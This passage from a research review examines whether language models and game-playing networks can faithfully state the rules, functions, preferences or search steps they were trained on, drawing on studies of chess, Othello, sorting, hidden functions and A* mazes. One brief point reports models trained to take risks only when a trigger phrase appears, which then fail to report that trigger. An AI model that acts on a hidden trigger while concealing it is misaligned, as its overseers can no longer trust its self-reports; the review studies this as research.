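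The failures also have more than one possible explanation. The models learned the tasks very narrowly and often did notably worse when a task changed slightly. For example, models that could sort a list had trouble inserting a new number into a sorted list. The researchers suggest that a method learned this narrowly may be harder to put into words and is less likely to be one that people would recognise.

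Training also damaged the models' ability to talk, most of all in chess, where training took much longer and the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move. Without ordinary instructions in the training data, they completely lost the ability to explain their moves. A bad explanation of a chess move may therefore show only that the model can no longer discuss chess. A simple control would be to ask the trained model about a position and a move that it had not chosen. If it could discuss those sensibly, its failure to explain its own moves would be less likely to come from a general inability to discuss chess.

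Several commenters on the post expected other models to do better. One suspected that models trained to reason would do better even if they first had to answer without written reasoning. Emil Ryd, one of the researchers, replied that gpt-oss-20b is such a model, and the commenter then found the results more surprising. Another expected different results from larger, newer models and on tasks a model had not been directly trained to do. Both models in the study are small, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these expectations remain untested.

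A third commenter explained the failures by suggesting that a model might learn a rule either as part of the character it plays as an assistant or as a habit of completing text in a certain way. A preference for risky bets fits the first description, because some people like risk and say so. Subtracting numbers assigned to Greek letters is more likely to be a habit, because hardly anyone would recognise the task and know the rule. The assistant would then give answers that follow the rule without being able to state it. This explanation is speculative, but it predicts that models will describe traits more accurately than procedures.

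### Letting the models reason in words

The researchers also trained both models on Hot Square Capture with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This time, the models could write any reasoning before giving a move. The researchers expected this to produce coherent reasons.

Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and they still could not state the rules or correctly justify their moves. Before training, both said they did not know the game. Afterwards, Llama described the rules incorrectly, and gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know them. The researchers suggest that the models could use their knowledge of the game only when choosing a move, not when answering a question. The training also rewarded good moves but not readable text, and the researchers had left out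 a common penalty that keeps a model's writing close to what it was before.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that whether a model's reasoning matches its moves in chess depends on what it learns before reinforcement learning. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B on either single best moves or lines of play four to six moves long. Both versions ended up about equally strong. The single-move version often played good moves unrelated to the reasoning it had just written, while the other version's reasoning mostly continued to match its moves. The researchers suggest that the single-move version may have been rationalising a move it had "already decided".

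They measured faithfulness only by having another model judge whether the reasoning and the move agreed. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which training checks the written steps as well as the final move. One of its measures, which also concerns only the text, is how often a model recommends the move it has just rated most likely to win.

### What a chess explanation conveys

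Models that already know chess don't need such training before they can talk about it, and their explanations often sound expert. Parfenova (2026) tested how much these explanations reveal about a move in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* GPT-4.1 mini solved endgame puzzles and explained its moves. Parfenova then removed every mention of the move from the explanations and asked other models to identify it. The table gives the share of moves that two of these models identified in 50 of the puzzles.

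| What the observer saw | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The position and the explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The position and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

When the explanations did not name the move, they helped the two observers so little that the gain could be due to chance. The observers were also poor at the task and often named no move, which counted as a failure, so better observers might benefit more. But for these two, most of the benefit came from the name of the move, and the reasons given for it did little to distinguish it from other moves.

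Some explanations barely depend on the position. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to imitate about 12,000 explained chess moves, after which the model wrongly announced checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions. It justified these false checkmates with a template, using nearly the same wording on unrelated boards. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the justifications had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for explanations of real moves. Later training that penalised illegal moves and false checkmates eliminated the false announcements.

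### How small networks sort

The four-task study compared the models' explanations with the rules of each task. It would be better to compare them with the models' own computations, parts of which researchers have recovered in networks built only to sort or play board games.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a network with a single layer of attention that sorts ten numbers between 0 and 50. The network writes the sorted list one number at a time. After writing a number, it attends mainly to the next larger number in the list and copies that to the output. If the list is 8, 3, 5, for example, it attends to 5 after writing 3, and to 8 after writing 5. Often, each of the network's two attention heads copies numbers from different parts of the range. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, one head instead learned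 to counteract the other's copying, which made the network more confident in its answers.

With a second layer, the same training can produce two different methods. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained networks with different random starting weights to sort 16 numbers. When they removed the second attention layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero.

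In networks that don't need the second layer, attention spreads over several numbers close to the right one, and later parts of the network seem to select among them. These networks fail when the candidates are too close together, as in a list of consecutive numbers, such as 21 to 36 in random order, or in longer lists, where the gaps between numbers are smaller. Networks that use both layers can sort these lists. Gatmiry and colleagues found evidence that the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. In typical cases, the second layer's attention picked out the right number about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the first.

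The explanation "I looked for the next larger number" would be fair for all these networks, but "I narrowed down the range and then searched within it" would fit only those that use both layers. An auditor could often distinguish the two kinds of network without inspecting their internals, by having them sort a list of consecutive numbers. Nobody has established whether Llama 3.1 8B or gpt-oss-20b sorts in either way, and both have many more layers, so they could use another method.

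### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, with no board or rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. When the researchers left all games with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model had not simply memorised games.

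Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity, and the best probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time. They then changed the activity so that the probes' output for one disc changed colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is evidence that it uses its internal representation of the board to make predictions.

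At first, this worked only with nonlinear probes. Linear ones were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. The earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model records whether a disc belongs to the player who is about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on that distinction can read the board.

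An auditor who relied on the first linear probes would have concluded that the model had no simple record of the board, and might have rejected a true statement such as "I kept track of whose discs were where". The record also doesn't show how the model gets from a board to a legal move, and Othello-GPT did not learn to choose good moves.

Othello-GPT can write only the names of squares, so it cannot explain its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) came closer to a model that could. They trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and some of the models had already learned language, although this often made them worse at Othello. With enough games, all seven had error rates below 0.1 percent and very similar internal representations of the game. Yuan and Søgaard tested the models' moves and compared their activity,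 but did not ask any of them how they played.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually choose a move by searching through many possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero does this too, but the neural network that suggests its moves also plays well without search, rating every legal move in a position in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether this network looks ahead to future moves or relies only on surface features of the current position.

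The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board, so they could test whether the activity for h4 affected the choice of the knight move.

It did, and the same was true of the corresponding square in other puzzles. The researchers patched in activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the player's move after next had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the square of the immediate move and the altered square, the most influential of the other squares had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37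 percent.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this single connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 percent in the probability of the correct move. A probe predicted the player's move after next with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

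The evidence would therefore give good support to an explanation that included "I saw that the rook could give checkmate on h4." It would give less support to a claim to have compared several plans, because the researchers examined only the best line of play, in difficult puzzles that the network solved. They also could not describe the algorithm in detail. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments and found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The results varied considerably with the type of position, so an explanation that is accurate for one puzzle could be wrong for another.

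Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the network finally chose a different one. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and later layers shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong this way.

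A faithful explanation of such a mistake would be something like "I found the winning sacrifice and then played a safe move instead". Few people would find this plausible, and a judge that checks whether the reasons support the move would probably grade it lower than a false explanation that praised the safe move.

### Connecting a chess network to a language model

Leela cannot explain its moves. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a later version of Leela to a small language model that reads its internal activity layer by layer. The combined system, QUEEN, recommends a move, predicts how play will continue and explains its choice in ordinary English. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

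Bhaskar and colleagues graded QUEEN's explanations on the strength of the recommended moves, on whether the predicted continuations contained mistakes, and on another model's rating of the prose's coherence. None of these measures compares an explanation with the way QUEEN chose the move. The team also considered whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and adds a justification. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 percent of 1,000 positions that had at least five moves of nearly equal value. This makes plain copying unlikely, but QUEEN could still choose its own move and justify it afterwards.

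Researchers do not yet seem to have traced how a network plays one of these games and then checked the network's own explanation against that trace. QUEEN would be a good candidate for this test. Researchers could change Leela's activity on the square of a future move and see whether the continuation in QUEEN's explanation changes too. They would first need to confirm that the newer version of Leela looks ahead the same way as the one Jenner and colleagues studied.

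The corresponding experiment for the models in the four-task study would be to look for the difference between the two numbers while the model does the lookup. Researchers could do this with a probe followed by an intervention, or with an activation verbalizer, which translates a model's internal activity into text. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested whether such tools could reveal a model's reasoning as it solved a maths problem in a single forward pass, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

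## Rules, functions and weights: models asked to state what they were trained to compute

The models trained on the hidden-subtraction lookup learned the rule but could not state it. In several other experiments where researchers also chose the rule, some models stated it correctly much more often. Two design differences help explain this. First, some researchers put examples of the rule in the prompt, where the model can read them as it answers. Others use the examples only for *fine-tuning* (further training that changes the network) and leave them out of the prompt when they ask for the rule. Second, the rules range from familiar ones, such as subtracting 1, to arbitrary sets of numbers.

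### Rules shown in the prompt

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a set of text-classification tasks called ArticulateRules. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", determines whether its label is true or false. In the basic version, the model reads 64 labelled inputs, then either labels a new one or states the rule in its own words.

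The researchers first checked whether a model's labels followed the rule, using both ordinary new inputs and inputs altered to catch models that followed a similar but different rule. For the rule "starts with the word 'bush'", for example, they changed "bush field lion river ring" to "shrub field lion river ring". A model that responds to the word's meaning would label the altered input wrongly. GPT-4 then graded the model's statement of the rule. A statement that differed from the intended rule still counted as correct if it described the model's labels on both kinds of input. Some doubt always remains, because a model could be following the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" and nobody would notice without testing that made-up word.

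For each model, Sherburn and colleagues used the three kinds of rule that it classified best:

| Model | Altered inputs labelled correctly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (size not published) | 93% | 72% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 labelled the inputs about equally well, so the gap between 7 and 72 percent mostly reflects how well they could state the rules. All three models are old, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

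Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, scored GPT-4's stated rules by running them as code. GPT-4 read sets of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels that followed a hidden rule. For each new set, it stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled the objects. GPT-3.5 translated the statements into Python, and the researchers corrected the translations. For 34 rules built from words such as "and", "or" and "not", the code matched 96.3 percent of GPT-4's labels. But only 15 of GPT-4's 34 final statements were equivalent to the true rule.

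One true rule accepted everything except non-blue circles. GPT-4's final statement was "rectangle or triangle", which wrongly excludes blue circles but fits 93 percent of the labels it had seen. The statement may still have faithfully described how GPT-4 was labelling the objects.

The 96.3 percent is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels and could simply apply it. Having to state a rule may also have changed how it labelled objects. In the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 percent of objects correctly when it only had to label them and 93.4 percent when it also had to state the rule. On 78 harder rules that involved comparisons with other objects in the set, accuracy also fell, from 73.7 to 68.7 percent, and none of GPT-4's final statements of those rules was right. Loo and colleagues ran each list only once, so chance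 may explain part of the drop. But one would expect such a drop if GPT-4 normally labels objects by a method that it does not put into words.

### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow their rules more closely. It then labelled more than 90 percent of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly for ten kinds of rule. They asked it to state the rule in 200 cases, and it got none right. They then tested it on each kind of rule after training it on correct statements of the other nine. It still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds, and above 15 percent on only one. GPT-3 often named the right word but the wrong condition. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", it answered that the input contained "sharp" and a noun.

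Fine-tuning had taught GPT-3 to label inputs well under many different rules, but it still had to work out the particular rule from the 32 labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers found that 16 examples are enough for a person to do this. GPT-3 therefore failed to describe a pattern that it could read in the prompt and was using correctly, rather than something stored in the network.

Training only on true and false labels may have damaged GPT-3's ability to describe anything, much as long training on chess moves damaged Llama's. Sherburn and colleagues raise another possible problem, that GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions by picking whichever statement looked more like the inputs. Given one right and one wrong statement, it chose the right one 84 percent of the time for rules of the form "contains both of these words", but only 8 percent of the time for "does not start with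 this word". Random guessing would give 50 percent.

### Functions without a name

In the next experiment, the model has no examples to read when it answers. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions of whole numbers, including *n* − 1, *n* + 14, and the remainders after division by 2 and by 3. They gave each function a meaningless six-letter name. Suppose that "rkadzu" stands for the remainder after division by 2. The training examples are short programs that print one value of the function:

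- rkadzu(19) gives 1
- rkadzu(−46) gives 0
- rkadzu(7) gives 1

No training example defines the function. After training, the researchers ask what rkadzu computes, and a correct reply is the Python expression `lambda n: n % 2`. They grade the reply by running it on a range of inputs, so any other expression that returns 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones would also pass.

The researchers also asked the model to invert the functions. For example, if the function is *n* − 1 and the output is −76, the input must have been −75. The model could do this although it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. Inversion is a weak test for the function that gives the remainder after division by 2, because half of all whole numbers are correct answers.

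Treutlein and colleagues estimated the guess rate for a definition by counting how often the model gave it when asked about other names. A model that picked from the 19 definitions without knowing which belonged to which name would be right one time in 19, or about 5 percent. The trained models could define most of the simple functions but had difficulty with those that combined multiplication and addition. They defined *n* − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time and *n* + 5 almost never. For *n* + 5, they often answered *n* + 1, *n* + 2 or *n* + 3, which is the right kind of function with the wrong number. In a separate experiment, models learned to define functions such as *n* + 883, so the size of the number was not the obstacle. The researchers could not explain why the models did so much better on *n* − 1 than on *n* + 5.

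Even a perfect definition would not show how the model computes the function. There were only 198 inputs, from −99 to 98, and the model saw each one about 13 times per function, so it could have memorised a table for rkadzu. It could also have checked whether the last digit was even, or divided by 2, and the reply `n % 2` would be correct in all three cases.

### Why models can state these functions

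Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internal activity of a model that had learned to state a function in this way. They trained Gemma 3 12B on functions including 3*x* + 2 using an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They placed the adapter in a single layer and looked at what it added to the model's activity on 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated text about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, so the adapter was doing little more than adding one fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in varying amounts.

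Wang and colleagues then removed the adapter and added only the vector, at the tokens of the function's made-up name. Doing this in early layers was often enough for the model to state the function, though less reliably than with the adapter. They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of the concept, which it uses for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that leads to it. The made-up name then works like a synonym for the concept, and the model can define the function and compute its values because it could already write about such functions and do the arithmetic.

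This explanation is incomplete. If the vector simply turned the made-up name into a known concept, it should resemble the difference between the model's activity for the two. The learned vectors did not, and they also differed between training runs. Still, the account explains how a model can learn to state a function without learning anything about its own steps, because the vector identifies which function to compute and the model already had the machinery to multiply and add.

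The account also predicts that models will have difficulty reporting rules that don't correspond to a single familiar concept. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that one vector could also make models report habits such as writing insecure code. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is harder to report. When Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only if a certain phrase was present, the models followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples but were worse than the original model at reporting that a trigger existed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which trains an adapter to produce reports, also notes that untrained reporting gets worse when behaviour depends on a trigger. The hidden-subtraction rule may be similarly hard to report, because "look up two numbers, subtract them and look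 up the result" is a procedure for which the model probably has no ready-made concept.

### Hidden preference weights

A familiar concept cannot help much if the rule consists of random numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, introduced the design that Atkinson and colleagues later used with invented characters and washing machines. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the things on offer, and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum:

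score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos are equal in everything else. Condo A has a high ceiling (0.9) and a large floor area (0.8), so it scores 54 − 32 = 22. Condo B has a lower ceiling (0.5) and a very small floor area (0.1), so it scores 30 − 4 = 26, and Macbeth chooses it. The training data contained 50 such choices per character but did not include the weights.

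After training, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind each model's choices. These estimates had a correlation with the intended weights of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Reported weights compared with those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
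| Original model, reporting on the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the guess rate, which is close to zero because preferences such as Macbeth's dislike of large condos can't be guessed. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared), and 0.74 means about 55 percent. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people was about 0.80. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

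Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports of preferences the researchers had not chosen. Plunkett and colleagues asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters (for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer) and estimated the weights the models used by default. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The guess rate is a bigger problem here, because common sense about cereal could shape both the choice and the report.

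Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also studied preferences that nobody had trained into the models. They gave models from four families, including GPT-5 mini, pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models chose one option from each pair and named the attribute that had mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones, but the attribute the LLM named was the most influential one in the regression only 61 percent of the time.

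That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a model that names a reason for its actual choice can score at most about 80 percent. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, its most influential attribute favours the option the model rejected, so the model's reason cannot match it. A stronger reason to doubt the explanations is that having just made the choice gave the models no visible advantage in explaining it. When Freedman and Toni asked the same models, in a new conversation and without asking for a choice, to rate how decisive each attribute was, the highest-rated attribute matched the regression 61.3 percent of the time.

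### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Where the examples are | Kind of rule | Correct statements | Guess rate or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherburn and colleagues, GPT-4 | In the prompt | Familiar | 72% | About 0% |
| Sherburn and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-3 | In the prompt | Familiar | 0% | About 0% |
| Loo and colleagues, GPT-4 | In the prompt | Logical combinations, many of them unusual | 15 of 34 | Not measured |
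| Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Only in the training data | Familiar | About 65% for *n* − 1, almost none for *n* + 5 | At most about 5% |
| Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o | Only in the training data | Arbitrary numbers | Correlation of 0.54 | Correlation of 0.10 |

A model's correct statement of a rule is weak evidence of self-knowledge if the model could infer the rule from examples in its prompt, because another reader could do the same. Removing the examples makes the test more informative but doesn't always make it harder. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of an unmodified GPT-3.5 and asked it the same questions, without letting it reason in writing. On average, it did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task.

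Familiar rules are easier to state but also easier to guess. Arbitrary rules are hard to guess, and the success with random preference weights shows that models can sometimes report them too. But Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes in their question and asked for a weight for each, so the model only had to fill in the numbers, while the models trained on the lookup had to come up with the subtraction themselves. Each set of weights also belonged to a named character, and each function to a made-up name, which may give a model something to attach the information to. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by training models on a mixture of two functions without names. On multiple-choice questions, the models identified the pair more often than they would have by guessing, but still did poorly.

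### Self-observation as a rival explanation

A model could correctly report a function by observing its own outputs, as an outsider would. Plunkett and colleagues took this outside approach when they fitted a regression to the model's outputs. Because they used the regression's estimates as the standard for judging the model's reports, those reports could at best match the estimates.

Because the conversations are separate, the model cannot use the simplest form of self-observation, reading its earlier choices. It might still recall training examples and work out the rule when asked. Treutlein and colleagues consider this unlikely because GPT-3.5 did so badly when the examples were in its prompt. They think the model learns the definition during fine-tuning.

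The model might also imagine what it would choose and base its report on that. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, this could explain an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own outputs better than other models with the same information could. But one imagined choice reveals very little about five weights, so this is a poor explanation of Plunkett and colleagues' results.

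The remaining explanation is that training a model on choices also stores a description of them. In a simple example, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words, and never asked it about this during training. Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" It had learned to link each question with a word, and could use that link both to answer the question and to predict how its answer would begin.

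Plunkett and colleagues accept that something similar may have happened in their experiment, and they take no position on whether the models introspected. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* goes further. It treats such reports as depending on privileged access (information about a model's internals that outsiders lack) and cites the success of steering vectors as support. But a steering vector could equally well store a description that the model later retrieves, so the vector experiments don't distinguish privileged access from retrieval.

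A more direct test compares a model with an observer that has learned from the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Both improved greatly, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data, so an outsider could learn whatever the models had learned about themselves.

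Even a report that draws on the model's internals may describe only the function the model computes. Suppose one of Macbeth's weights is much larger than the rest. A model could compute the full weighted sum, or it could compare the most important attribute first and consider the others only when the options are close. Both methods would nearly always lead to the same choices, and the correct report of the weights would be the same. An auditor couldn't determine from these experiments which method the model used, because the researchers never asked about the steps and had no record of them.

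### Whether choices and reports share a source

A 2026 follow-up by Atkinson and colleagues separates some of these possibilities. They trained Qwen3 32B on choices alone and tested it at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. At the earlier point, anyone with a list of the model's choices could have estimated its weights quite well, but the model could not report them accurately. Its later success is therefore hard to explain as inference from its own behaviour, which had changed so little.

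Atkinson and colleagues suggest that where the information is stored matters. When they removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that had failed to give accurate reports when they trained all of it. Its reports became markedly better. A network computes its layers in order, so whichever later layers produce the report can use information stored in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the function 3*x* + 2, which Gemma could state after training in one early layer but hardly at all after training in every layer.

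Not every model showed this delay. Gemma 4 31B also learned to report its weights accurately, but without a period of good choices and poor reports. Some smaller Qwen3 models ended up with reports negatively correlated with their choices.

Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, with one new character per pair, to test whether choices and reports use the same stored information. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of a small adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The similarity (1 for identical patterns) averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Layer 38 was the most important for reports in both groups. For choices, the most important layer was also 38 in the first group, but 49 in the second.

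This is evidence that accurate reports came partly from the same source as the choices. A separately learned description would not need to share that source. But every accurate model was built on the later version of Qwen3 32B and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the versions. The shared source is also the stored weights, not the process of weighing. To test whether a model can report its steps, researchers would need to take two models that make the same choices by different known methods and ask each which method it uses.

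## Written search steps checked against the A* algorithm

Researchers can train a model to write its steps before its answer, rather than asking it afterwards how it found the answer. If the steps imitate an exactly specified algorithm, a program can check every one of them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mazes by writing out the steps of the A* search algorithm. The models sometimes found a correct path after writing steps that broke the algorithm's rules. Models trained on steps from the wrong mazes usually found correct paths more often than those trained on the right steps.

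### A* on a small grid

A* finds a shortest path from a start square to a goal. It gives every square *n* that it reaches a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g* is the number of moves from the start to the square, and *h* estimates the number of moves from there to the goal. In these mazes, *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. No move can lower *h* by more than one, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest path.

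The algorithm keeps an open list of squares it has reached but not explored, and a closed list of squares it has explored. At each turn, it moves the open square with the lowest score to the closed list and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows its moves back to the start to get the path. Here is a small example:

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
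|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 1 | free | start | wall | free |
| *y* = 0 | free | free | free | goal |

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, devised a way to write the search as text that a model can learn from. A "create" line adds a square to the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. Each line gives the square's coordinates, then *g* and *h*, both marked with a "c" for cost. The search above begins like this:

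| Line | What happens | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 1 c0 c3 | The start goes on the open list | 3 |
| close 1 1 c0 c3 | A* explores the start | 3 |
| create 0 1 c1 c4 | It finds the square to the left, away from the goal | 5 |
| create 1 0 c1 c2 | It finds the square below | 3 |
| close 1 0 c1 c2 | It explores the square below, which has the lower score | 3 |

Over five more lines, the search moves through (2, 0) to the goal at (3, 0). A* never explores the two squares on the left, which both score 5.

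Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a verifier that replays such a trace line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It recognises seven kinds of error:

- a line that it cannot read
- a line that refers to a wall, such as (2, 1)
- a new square that does not border the one just closed, such as (3, 0) straight after (1, 0)
- closing a square that is not on the open list
- closing a square a second time
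- a trace that ends without closing the goal
- a final path that differs from the one the trace leads to

A single error makes the whole trace invalid, but none of the seven errors concerns the score *f*. A trace that closed (0, 1) before (1, 0) would break the rule that defines A* but still count as valid. Valmeekam and colleagues say they did not check whether traces or paths were optimal. A valid trace is therefore a legal search that a different algorithm could also have produced, such as one that explores squares in the order it finds them.

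### Correct paths after invalid searches

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Each was trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, along with their A* traces and paths. One model's mazes had corridors without loops, so only one route connected any two squares. The other's had walls placed at random over 30 to 50 percent of the grid. The researchers tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five kinds and accepted any legal path to the goal, even if it was not the shortest.

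| Test mazes | Corridor model: correct paths | Valid traces among these | Scattered-wall model: correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, as in training | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Corridors with many short dead ends | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Caves with open chambers | 0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
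| Scattered walls | 0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

On familiar mazes, about 18 of the corridor model's 799 correct paths followed an invalid trace. Correct paths followed invalid traces more often on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 corridor mazes whose A* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in this range, it solved 67.8 percent, and 87.9 percent of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes with traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2 percent, and only 51.8 percent of its correct paths had valid traces. This last figure is based on just 81 correct paths from 500 mazes.

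Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not its underlying mechanism. The figures suggest that the model could also have learned the algorithm and made occasional errors. Each line of a trace has five tokens, so the hardest traces have 800 to 900 lines, and a single error makes a trace invalid. If errors were independent, one in every 1,300 lines would invalidate about half of these traces. We would usually accept that a person with that error rate had learned the procedure.

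Length explains only part of the drop, though. Within the training range, 87.9 percent of traces were valid, which corresponds to roughly one error in 3,500 lines. At that rate, about 78 percent of the hardest traces would have been valid. The model therefore made more errors per line on mazes longer than any it had learned from.

Lehnert and colleagues' results also suggest that models can learn more than the style of A* traces. On more than 90 percent of new mazes of the kind used in training, their models reproduced the A* trace and path exactly, often over thousands of tokens. But when Valmeekam and colleagues used their verifier to check traces from that project's models, they found a significant number of correct paths with invalid traces.

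### Traces from the wrong maze

To find out whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled them among the training mazes. Each training example had a maze, followed by the search trace of a maze with different walls and a different goal, and then the correct path for the first maze. Models trained this way wrote well-formed traces for mazes they had not been given, and none of the traces was valid.

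| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
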